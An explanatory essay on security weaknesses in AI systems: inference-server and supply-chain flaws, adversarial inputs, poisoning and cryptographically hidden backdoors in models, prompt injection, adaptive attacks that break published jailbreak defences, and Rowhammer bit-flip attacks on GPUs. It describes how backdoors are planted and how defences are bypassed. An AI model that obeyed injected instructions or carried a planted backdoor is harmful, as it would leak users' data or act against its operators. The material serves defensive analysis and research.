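The attacker in these experiments is an ordinary customer who sends valid requests and can't choose whose answer is corrupted or what the wrong answer says. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the triggering text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. The flaw therefore doesn't work like prompt injection, where the attacker's text acts as an instruction. Their main case is a breach of integrity because it corrupts answers, but Brachfeld reports that some of the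 flaws also made one user's private prompt appear in another user's session, which is a breach of confidentiality.

Flaws like these are easy to mistake for errors of the model. If a customer asks the robot company about a parcel and the answer contains a stranger's address, the customer will probably think the model made it up, as language models are known to do. The server has not crashed and has logged the request as successful. An engineer who investigates will probably repeat the question with no other traffic and get a correct answer. The error is gone because the other request that caused it is absent, but the change looks like the model's usual inconsistency. The company might then spend weeks adjusting the model when the fault is in the software around it.

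The slowdowns are less subtle but also produce no error message. In one test, eight clients used a vLLM server and normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the start of an answer. They had completed 3,618 requests when a single attacker began sending valid requests, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During the attack, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first word, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds, and then none did until the attack stopped. The attacker's requests burdened the central loop that drives every client's work, and the operating system kept suspending that loop, so the delay was more than ordinary queueing behind a slow request.

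GRIEF found a crash in SGLang within about two minutes. The crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to different customers. The timetable contained 53 events, each acceptable by itself, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the set that was loaded. Testing each request separately would therefore have missed the bug.

Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on their own servers, and they acknowledge that how severe the flaws are in real use depends on how an operator separates customers and limits their requests. Giving each customer a separate engine avoids the mix-ups between customers but requires more hardware.

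### Services without a login

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads the temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors of a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large models) and publishes them for other monitoring programs. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read this data without a login. In four scans between March and May 2026, these servers listed over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million and belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

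Strangers could see which hardware an organisation had and how busy it was. About a quarter of the servers also exposed profiling pages, which show developers where a program uses time and memory. Some of these pages hold a request open for as long as the caller asks, so enough simultaneous requests can exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. The operator can then no longer monitor the GPUs, and the load may slow down any model running on the same machine. NVIDIA published the flaw as CVE-2026-47483 on 28 July 2026, with a severity score of 8.2. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) classifies it as a missing limit on resources and listed no known exploitation at the time.

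Lava's researchers first assumed that the operators had misconfigured the tool, but then they got the same behaviour from NVIDIA's unmodified official package. NVIDIA now disables the profiling pages by default.

It is harder to judge whether the missing login is itself a flaw. Suppose the manual says to use a tool only on a closed network, and an operator puts it on the internet anyway. The maker can fairly argue that the tool has no flaw, because the manual states a threat model in which attackers can't reach it. Requiring a login would also mean that somebody has to issue and renew a password for every program that reads the measurements, and an expired password might leave the operator without measurements during an emergency.

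This argument is much weaker if the tool accepts connections from anywhere by default, because many people keep the default settings and a maker can foresee that. The two thousand exposed servers also weaken the argument, but Lava couldn't count exporters behind firewalls, so we can't tell from its scans how common the mistake is. It may also be unclear whose mistake it is. Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs, confirmed that its customers had installed all 71 of the exposed exporters on its machines. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda says that customers often don't know what they are inheriting or exposing.

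Closed networks also have intruders, and a tool without a login offers them no further resistance.

Makers treat the matter unevenly. AMD's equivalent of the exporter accepted connections on any network address. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026) gives this flaw alone a critical score of 9.2, because a remote attacker could change the GPU's configuration. A missing login in NVIDIA's KAI Scheduler, which allocates GPUs to jobs, has its own CVE entry. Cybersecurity Help's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function in NVIDIA KAI Scheduler* (2026) rates it medium because it exposes sensitive information.

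The best test of whether a missing login is a flaw seems to be what a stranger can do under the default settings. A tool that shows temperatures only to its own machine is fine without a login, but one that lets anyone on the internet exhaust its memory is not. The result can vary within one product. According to Cyera's advisory, Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default with no login, but a researcher cited by The Hacker News found that the Windows version listens only to the machine it runs on.

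Blame helps decide who should fix the problem, but it matters less for whether an AI system in use meets the requirement of resilience, because the 2019 guidelines cover the infrastructure as it is. An exposed tool may have no CVE entry because its maker considers the exposure the operator's error, but intruders can still use it, as they did with Ray and Langflow, two other AI tools.

### Packages that attackers have tampered with

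An operator can also install an attacker's code even when the software itself has no errors. LiteLLM is a Python package that programs use to call models from many providers. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports that it has over 95 million downloads a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malware that ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server.

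In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the attack to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that automatically checked their project's code. The project hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, and at some point it ran one that attackers had tampered with. The scanner shared an environment with the steps that publish new releases, and that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials. By their account, the tampered scanner read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload their own packages directly to PyPI.

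LiteLLM's source code stayed clean throughout, but the published packages didn't match it, so even a line-by-line review of the source would have found nothing. This is a problem for the strict reading, because even if every component an operator chose were free of flaws, the operator would still need assurance that the components they received were the ones they had chosen.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but it tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package within a window of more than five hours to check their systems. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that the versions were available for "just a few hours". At 95 million downloads a month, the package would be downloaded around 88,000 times in 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been of older versions, so there were probably far fewer victims.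 The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and, according to Willison, several kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Attackers can use credentials stolen in one break-in to carry out the next. Akamai (2026) describes a series of attacks in which they apparently did this, tampering with KICS, another security scanner, on 23 March, then with LiteLLM, and on 27 March with a package from the communications company Telnyx. They may also have interfered with the warnings. FutureSearch first reported the LiteLLM compromise to PyPI, and its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) notes that the owner's account closed the public discussion as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

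Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy with fixed versions of its components, were not affected. Dholakia and Jaff have since separated the scanner from the publishing steps, begun replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones, and planned a waiting period before the project adopts new versions of other people's packages. However, waiting also delays security fixes. An operator who delayed every update by a month would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM, but would also have run the vulnerable Ollama for a month longer. Operators usually can't tell in advance whether a new update is malicious or fixes a flaw.

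Ollama's Windows version had a related problem, which The Hacker News also reported. The program didn't check the digital signature on its own updates, so anyone who controlled the update server could make it install a malicious program. This flaw alone gave an attacker temporary control, because the next genuine update overwrote the false one. But a second flaw let the server choose where on the disk the file went, including the folder of programs that Windows starts at every login, so the two together gave lasting control. Each flaw has a severity score of 7.7, below the critical level, which supports the strict side's point that assessors can't safely judge flaws one at a time.

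### What is peculiar to AI software

Many of these types of flaw are older than language models. In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw let strangers read the memory of web servers by sending a message that misstated its own length, which is essentially the same error as Ollama's. Aqua Security's *300,000+ Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks* describes missing logins and exposed profiling pages in monitoring software that many kinds of companies use. Trivy and Telnyx's package aren't AI products either. An experienced security engineer would recognise nearly all of the flaws above, and the usual remedies apply.

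People in the field often blame these flaws on the speed of AI development. Oligo says that open-source AI projects put performance first and that developers borrow from each other to keep up. Kadkoda says that companies are adding GPUs faster than they can secure them. Both explanations are plausible, and ShadowMQ fits the first. But Oligo and Kadkoda's employer both sell security products, and neither compared AI projects with other software that changes quickly. Programmers were also copying flawed code long before the rush to release inference engines.

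The cost of the hardware has a clearer effect. Cloud companies have long shared machines among customers, but they usually give each customer a virtual machine, which keeps that customer's programs and memory separate from everyone else's. An inference engine runs several customers' requests through one program in a single batch to get more work out of each GPU. One bookkeeping error can then leak data from one customer to another. Because GPUs are expensive, attackers also have reason to hijack them for their computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

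AI software also tends to have access to many secrets. LiteLLM, for example, needs keys for every model provider it calls. Engineers often connect coding agents to Ollama, and the files and tool results those agents handle pass through the server's memory, where the 2026 flaw could expose them. Companies generally know that password managers and build servers, which also hold many secrets, are sensitive, but they may not think the same of a model server that somebody set up for an experiment.

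The problem with the least precedent is that software faults can pass for a language model's ordinary mistakes. If a payroll program prints a colleague's salary on someone's payslip, the recipient knows that the program is broken. A model's answers have no fixed correct form, and users are used to its mistakes, so they are bad at noticing a fault in the software that runs it. Operators who want to notice such faults have to look for them, for example by regularly sending questions with known answers while the system is busy with other people's requests.

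## Weaknesses in the trained model

An attacker can also get the answer they want from a model while every program around it works correctly. They may alter a picture so that the delivery robot's network misreads it, tamper with the pictures the network learns from, or write a message that a language model follows as if its operator had written it. Security specialists disagree about whether such weaknesses are vulnerabilities. If they are, the strict reading is much harder to satisfy.

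### Is a learned weakness a vulnerability?

Ollama's missing size check was a coding error. The developers meant the server to read only the numbers in the file, so the code departed from a specification, even if nobody had written it down. The mistake was in one routine, and correcting it removed the flaw for everyone who installed the update.

The robot's network might label a person in a patterned raincoat as free pavement. Its developers gave it labelled pictures and kept the weights that worked well on them, so the mistake breaks no written rule for recognising people. It comes from many weights acting together, most of which also help the network recognise other things. The developers can add pictures of the raincoat and train the network again, but they still won't know what it will do with the next pattern.

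NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* concludes from differences like these that models should not normally get CVE entries. An entry is useful when it identifies a specific weakness that somebody can fix, whereas altered inputs work against machine-learning systems in general. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that runs a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. It allows one possible exception, for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because users can identify and replace the file containing the tampered weights.

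The database comparison is imperfect because application developers can reliably keep a visitor's text from acting as a database command, but nobody can as reliably keep hostile pictures or sentences from misleading a model. Assigning the fault to the application therefore makes its developers responsible for a problem they can't fully solve.

On the opposing view, both kinds of weakness let an outsider change what the system does, and the requirement of resilience concerns only whether outsiders can do this. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition that fits this view. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of flaws, and it counts as a vulnerability any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, including an unwritten one. Design decisions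 and changes in a system's surroundings can cause a vulnerability, as can coding errors. There is also a precedent for CVE entries without a faulty line of code. MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints, has one for a weakness in its mathematics, which every program that used MD5 inherited, however carefully it was written.

In a published note, the centre describes classifiers trained by gradient descent as open to arbitrary misclassification. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce errors. Nearly all modern neural networks are trained this way, so the note covers nearly all of them. The note has a number in the centre's own series but no CVE number, although Spring and colleagues point out that the CVE rules would permit one. Under those rules, an issue counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, and the bodies that assign numbers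 have wide discretion in other cases.

Companies have used that discretion differently. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems lists prompt injection and altered inputs as vulnerabilities and grades them by what the attacker gains. Taking another user's data is rated critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and one step lower if the victim has to click. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its policy on CVE numbers and asks people to report them through other channels. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

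The CVE catalogue is a poor guide to how secure a model is. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports only one known entry, as of September 2022, that concerned a machine-learning model. The model was a spam filter that attackers could copy by querying it, and the copy helped them get past the original. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a separate register for model flaws instead of stretching the CVE system to fit them.

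NVIDIA's argument is reasonable as advice about the catalogue, but it doesn't settle what resilience requires. The 2019 guidelines list the model as a possible target, and a pedestrian is in the same danger whether a memory error or the model's weights cause the robot to misjudge the pavement. If learned weaknesses didn't count, a robot could satisfy the strict reading even if a person wearing a particular raincoat could make it drive at them.

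Whether a weakness matters depends on where people use the model. Spring and colleagues say that stickers on stop signs were not a vulnerability of machine learning before self-driving cars existed.

### Inputs altered to cause an error

Let f be a classifier and x a picture, written as a list of numbers. An attacker who may change the picture by at most ε succeeds if there is a change d such that

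|d| ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

The size |d| is often measured as the largest change to any single number in the list. Image files usually store the brightness of each colour on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 means no value may move by more than four steps, a change people rarely notice.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplied each number by either +0.01 or −0.01, added up the results and compared the total with a threshold. If an attacker moves every number by 4/255 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 23.6. If changes of the same size have random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.06. The attacker's changes therefore have nearly 400 times the effect. Real networks behave roughly like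 this sum for very small changes, although they are more complicated overall. This is why a network that copes well with a dirty lens can still fail against an attacker.

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures during training and teach the network to label them correctly, but it doesn't help enough. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested networks from a public ranking of robust models on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, with ε = 4/255. A strong suite of automated attacks overturned 260 of one network's correct answers, reducing its accuracy from 79.1% to 53.1%.

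Another network in the same test scored 48.4% against a single method of attack and 42.4% against the stronger suite. The suite therefore succeeded on at least 60 pictures where the single method had failed. Any such score is an upper limit on a network's robustness, since a better attack can only lower it.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models on each of its benchmarks were between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the median model built without this defence. The gap has narrowed but not closed. This is a difficult trade-off for the robot's maker, because a network that resists doctored pictures might miss more pedestrians when nobody is attacking.

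Could a network meet the condition for every picture? No classifier that gives more than one answer can. If you change a picture of a person into a picture of empty pavement in tiny steps, the answer has to switch somewhere, and the pictures on either side of the switch differ by less than ε. A developer can only demand stability for pictures whose correct label is clear, and must first say which pictures those are. (For some networks and some pictures, mathematicians can then prove that no change within ε alters the answer.)

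Spring and colleagues object that researchers favour small changes mainly because they are easy to analyse. Permission to alter a file is usually all or nothing, so an intruder who can shift the robot's camera values by four steps can probably replace the whole picture. A passer-by with a sticker can change only the part of the picture it covers, but can change that part as much as they like. A network that was perfectly stable at ε = 4/255 might still fail against the sticker.

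### Poisoned training data

Attackers who can tamper with the training data can plant a weakness in the model instead of having to find one. They often plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor, just as random messages miss the one bad value in 2^32.

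Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, so one could hope that the volume of text gave some protection.

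Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data is what matters. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran each combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

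The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this harmless effect because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger models' training tokens.

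Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to its job. They used poisoned examples to train a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests whenever the requests included a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than on their share of the training data.

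These results undermine the belief that a model becomes safe from poisoning as its training set grows. They also make poisoning look easier than most people had assumed, since publishing 250 web pages takes little effort. Getting those pages into somebody else's training set is harder, and the researchers skipped that step by adding the documents themselves. Their largest model is also small by current standards, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The experiments therefore don't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a more dangerous behaviour in a leading commercial model.

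Repairing a poisoned model is also unlike patching a program. The developer can remove the bad documents and retrain, but that requires knowing which documents were bad and paying for training again.

### Text that a model treats as an instruction

Suppose the robot company's language model reads customers' delivery notes, and one customer adds an instruction to their note to reveal the previous customer's address. If the model follows it, that customer has carried out a prompt injection.

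Engineers often compare this with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s on websites that use databases. (SQL is a language for giving commands to a database.) If a website pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can write text that changes the command. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program passes the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never executes the text.

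In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database engine treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives the operator's instructions and any untrusted text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the untrusted text as data and training the model to give priority to the operator. But this only makes the model tend to treat instructions and data differently, and no mechanism enforces the distinction. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

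He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead. Security engineers use this term for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises limiting what the model can do after it reads a stranger's text, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

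This argument is about how current language models work. It doesn't prove that no model could ever separate instructions from data, and David C words it cautiously. But operators have to decide what to do with the models they have, and even a perfect remedy can take a long time to spread. He says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, well over a decade after people first described them.

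Developers do patch particular cases. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a CVE entry for a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. GitLab fixed the flaw in later versions. A machine-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar flaw that let a specially prepared link make Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, send out a user's data. Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

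Cases like these partly support NVIDIA's view, since each company could remove a specific fault from a specific product. According to minutes of the CVE Board, its AI working group also thinks most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. But patching an application closes only one route to the data. If David C is right, the model is still vulnerable to other untrusted text that reaches it.

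### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have published many defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, often with excellent test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) suspected that the tests were too easy. Most developers had tried their defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack program run with little computing power. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works.

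The researchers retested 12 defences in this way. Some add warnings or markers to the prompt, while others train the model on examples of attacks. For each defence, the researchers chose a suitable attack from a small set of methods, including automated search and reinforcement learning, and adapted it. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. For most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

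The choice of test can greatly change how strong a defence appears. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences designed to keep the model focused on the user's real task. As few as 1% of attacks from a standard list got past them, but more than 95% did when the researchers used a search that adapted to the defence.

A fixed list tests a defence only against attacks written before the defence existed. An attacker has no reason to use only those, so a low failure rate on the list isn't an estimate of risk. The risk estimate that the graded reading requires is therefore even harder to get for a language model.

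Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself and gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail rather than how much effort it would take to break. Their results therefore don't show that defending a language model is hopeless. An operator who combines several defences and blocks customers after repeated attempts may do better, but would still have to show this by testing against attackers who know about all of these measures.

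### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer instead of the outside attackers discussed so far. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell these alterations to applicants.

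Honest training produces a classifier h, while dishonest training produces a classifier g and a key. Given any input x, someone with the key can quickly compute an input x′ close to x for which g(x′) ≠ g(x). This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell g from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

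If the bank can only send inputs to the classifier and see its answers, the trainer can plant such a backdoor in any model. The trainer uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a part to the model that looks for a valid signature in the fine details of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. To trigger the backdoor without the key, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof doesn't cover a bank that can read the weights, since the bank might notice the added part.

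Goldwasser and colleagues also found a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called Random Fourier Features. The classifier computes cosines of many random weighted sums of the input, and training determines only how much each cosine counts. The trainer follows this method on unaltered data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a certain small vector to the input reverses the sign of the cosines, which reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which most cryptographers think is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result, under a different assumption, for random networks with one hidden layer.

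Where undetectable backdoors exist, no efficient test can certify an honest classifier as robust to altered inputs. Such a test would also reject the backdoored classifier, in which every input has a harmful neighbour, and so detect the backdoor. A buyer who accepts the strict reading can't get evidence for it by examining the model.

The theorem assumes that certain computational problems are hard. Nobody has proved this, although much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. The result for a buyer who has the weights covers only two simple kinds of model, not today's large language models. The theorem also assumes that the trainer is dishonest. A bank that specifies the training method could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company used them, but this doesn't help a bank that is paying for the company's expertise in choosing a method. Training the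 model a little further may not help either, because the signature backdoor survives it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) showed that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. A simple example is a function for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. The input x may contain a trigger, so the buyer picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and r instead, and subtracts the answers to get f(x). Each of these inputs looks random by itself, so the trigger is very unlikely to be in either. Real classification tasks rarely have such a convenient structure. The method that removes every backdoor assumes that the correct answers lie close to a function with a particular mathematical form, and it is unclear how many practical tasks satisfy this.

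*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented the theoretical construction and derived an exact way to draw the tampered random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on examples with and without the trigger produces a model that responds to new triggers, so the training procedure has learned the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the model follows it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

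Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, and did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard rule. This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the dishonest trainer controls the random numbers or the weights as well as the labels. The result is encouraging for a defender who has already collected examples of the trigger, for instance after an attack. Kaneko leaves open how to get those examples, and a model like those of Souly and colleagues provides none until somebody types the phrase.

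## Flaws in the hardware

An attacker may be able to corrupt an AI system even if every program in it is correct and the model is exactly the one its developers trained. Correct code still relies on the chip to work as its manual describes. If memory returns a different number from the one a program stored, the program goes on calculating with the wrong number. Manufacturers can sometimes work around such a flaw with a setting or a software update, usually with some loss of speed, but an update cannot change the chip's circuits, so a full fix may require a new chip.

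### How reading memory can change it

A GPU keeps a model's weights in DRAM, the same kind of memory as a computer's main memory. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors sit in rows. To read any bit, the chip has to activate the whole row, which means copying it into a buffer. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second.

Activating a row of memory cells slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and their capacitors lose charge a little faster. Normally the next refresh restores the charge before any bit changes. But in an attack called Rowhammer, a program activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes, which can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit changes. The program never writes to the neighbouring row and may have no permission to access it, so it breaks none of the operating system's access rules.

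The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites figures showing that the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers responded with a protection called target row refresh, in which the memory chip looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can only track a few rows at once, so attackers also activate decoy rows.

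*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show that this works on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers worked out that the card's memory refreshes every 23 milliseconds and that its protection tracks 16 rows in each bank (a section of memory whose rows share one buffer), so an attacker has to spread the activations over at least 17 rows. They could fit about 393,000 activations of one bank between refreshes, or roughly 16,400 per row over 24 rows. The most sensitive cell they found needed 12,300 to flip. Because the margin was so narrow, 30 hours of hammering per bank produced only eight flips in four banks.

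### One flipped bit in a model

Eight flips in about half a gigabyte sounds harmless, and most flips in a model's weights are. The damage depends on which bit changes. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m, and a normal number has the value

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, and m is 0. If the top exponent bit flips, e becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005, and the network works as before.

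A network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. One weight of 32,768 can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, and the distorted sum affects every later layer. Most weights in a trained network lie between −2 and 2, and any weight in that range has a 0 in the top exponent position, so the attacker has many targets.

Lin and colleagues tried four of their bit flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips fell on the top exponent bit, and each reduced the accuracy of all five networks to around 0.1% or less, which is about what guessing among 1,000 categories would achieve. One of them reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other two flips fell in the fraction and had almost no effect. Versions of the networks with 32-bit weights avoided the collapse only because none of the flips happened to land on their top exponent bit.

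The attacker in this experiment was another customer taking turns on the same card. The researchers used a memory manager that gives freed memory directly to the next program that requests it, so the attacker could release a block containing a weak cell and have the victim's model loaded there. They allowed 50 placements per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result, but eight placements were usually enough.

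The attacker has to run their own program on the GPU. Someone renting the same card can do that, as can an intruder who got in through one of the pickle flaws in inference engines, but someone who only types questions into a chatbot can't.

An operator would soon notice a classifier that is right once in a thousand tries, but a delivery robot might hit someone first. Bit flips can also cause subtler changes. *GPUHammer* cites earlier research that used them to plant backdoors, and Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, mention an attack that used bit flips to jailbreak a language model.

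### From one bit to the whole computer

The attacks of 2026 mostly target the card's page tables rather than the weights. Each program uses its own private addresses, which a page table translates into physical locations in memory. Programs can't reach each other's data because their tables don't point to it. NVIDIA's driver stores these tables in the card's own memory, where a bit flip can change them like any other data.

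If an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 5 (0101 in binary), flipping the first bit makes it point to page 13 (1101). If page 13 holds part of a page table, the attacker can write their own entries there and read or change anything on the card. Most of the effort goes into placing the page tables where a bit flip will have this effect, and each research group did this differently.

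Each entry also records whether a page is in the card's memory or in the computer's main memory, so an attacker who controls the table can try to access main memory too. The IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device may access, can block this. Hu and colleagues gained read and write access to all of main memory, as did Wan, Guo and colleagues in *GeForge*, but both groups needed the IOMMU to be off. The usual firmware settings leave it disabled, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

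*GPUBreach* got past an active IOMMU. The IOMMU leaves a small area of main memory open so that the card can write messages to NVIDIA's driver. Each message includes a count of its pieces. The driver copied the pieces into a buffer with room for 16 without checking the count, so a hijacked card could set the count to 17 and overwrite the data after the buffer. The researchers used this to obtain root access, which is complete control of the computer. Ollama's developers had made a similar mistake by trusting the size given in a model file.

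This last step exploits a software flaw, which NVIDIA can fix. Lin and colleagues found dozens of similar unchecked values in the driver. The driver's developers had assumed that data from the card would be correct, which was reasonable until somebody could take over the card from an ordinary program.

The team also demonstrated three attacks that stayed within the card. They stole a secret key from an encryption library in 44 of 1,000 trials, during the short time the key was in memory. They read out a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% and changed the running time by less than 7%. This last attack left the classifiers' weights unaltered, so an operator who checked them for tampering would not have detected it.

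### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer is to switch on error-correcting memory (ECC). On these cards, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit in the group and detect two. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%, so many operators leave it off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out vulnerable card models with ECC off by default.

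ECC stopped every published attack on these cards until September 2026, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got around it in *GPUThor*. They found that the card merges some repeated requests for the same row, which had weakened earlier attacks, and that the memory's built-in protection acts far less often than researchers had assumed. By adapting to both, they activated the target row 6.6 times as often as in *GPUHammer*. On an RTX A6000, they caused 57,247 bit flips across four memory banks.

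ECC failed so abruptly because the expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips. If n flips land at random among N groups of 16 bytes, about n²/2N groups receive two of them. A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million groups. At the rate that *GPUThor* quotes for *GDDRHammer*, 95 flips per bank, an attacker would expect a double flip in one bank out of 1,900, and the card has only 384. (Hu and colleagues' own average of 129 makes little difference.) At 14,311 flips per bank, 150 times as many, the formula gives 12 double flips in every bank, an increase of more than 20,000 times. Lin and colleagues counted 53 in four banks, or about 13 in each.

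Error-correcting code (ECC) memory was designed for reliability, but operators have come to use it for security. When stray radiation or ageing parts cause bit flips, two in the same 16 bytes are so rare that it is good enough to detect them and stop the machine. An attacker, however, can cause flips deliberately by accessing nearby memory rows over and over, and can continue until two occur in the same 16 bytes.

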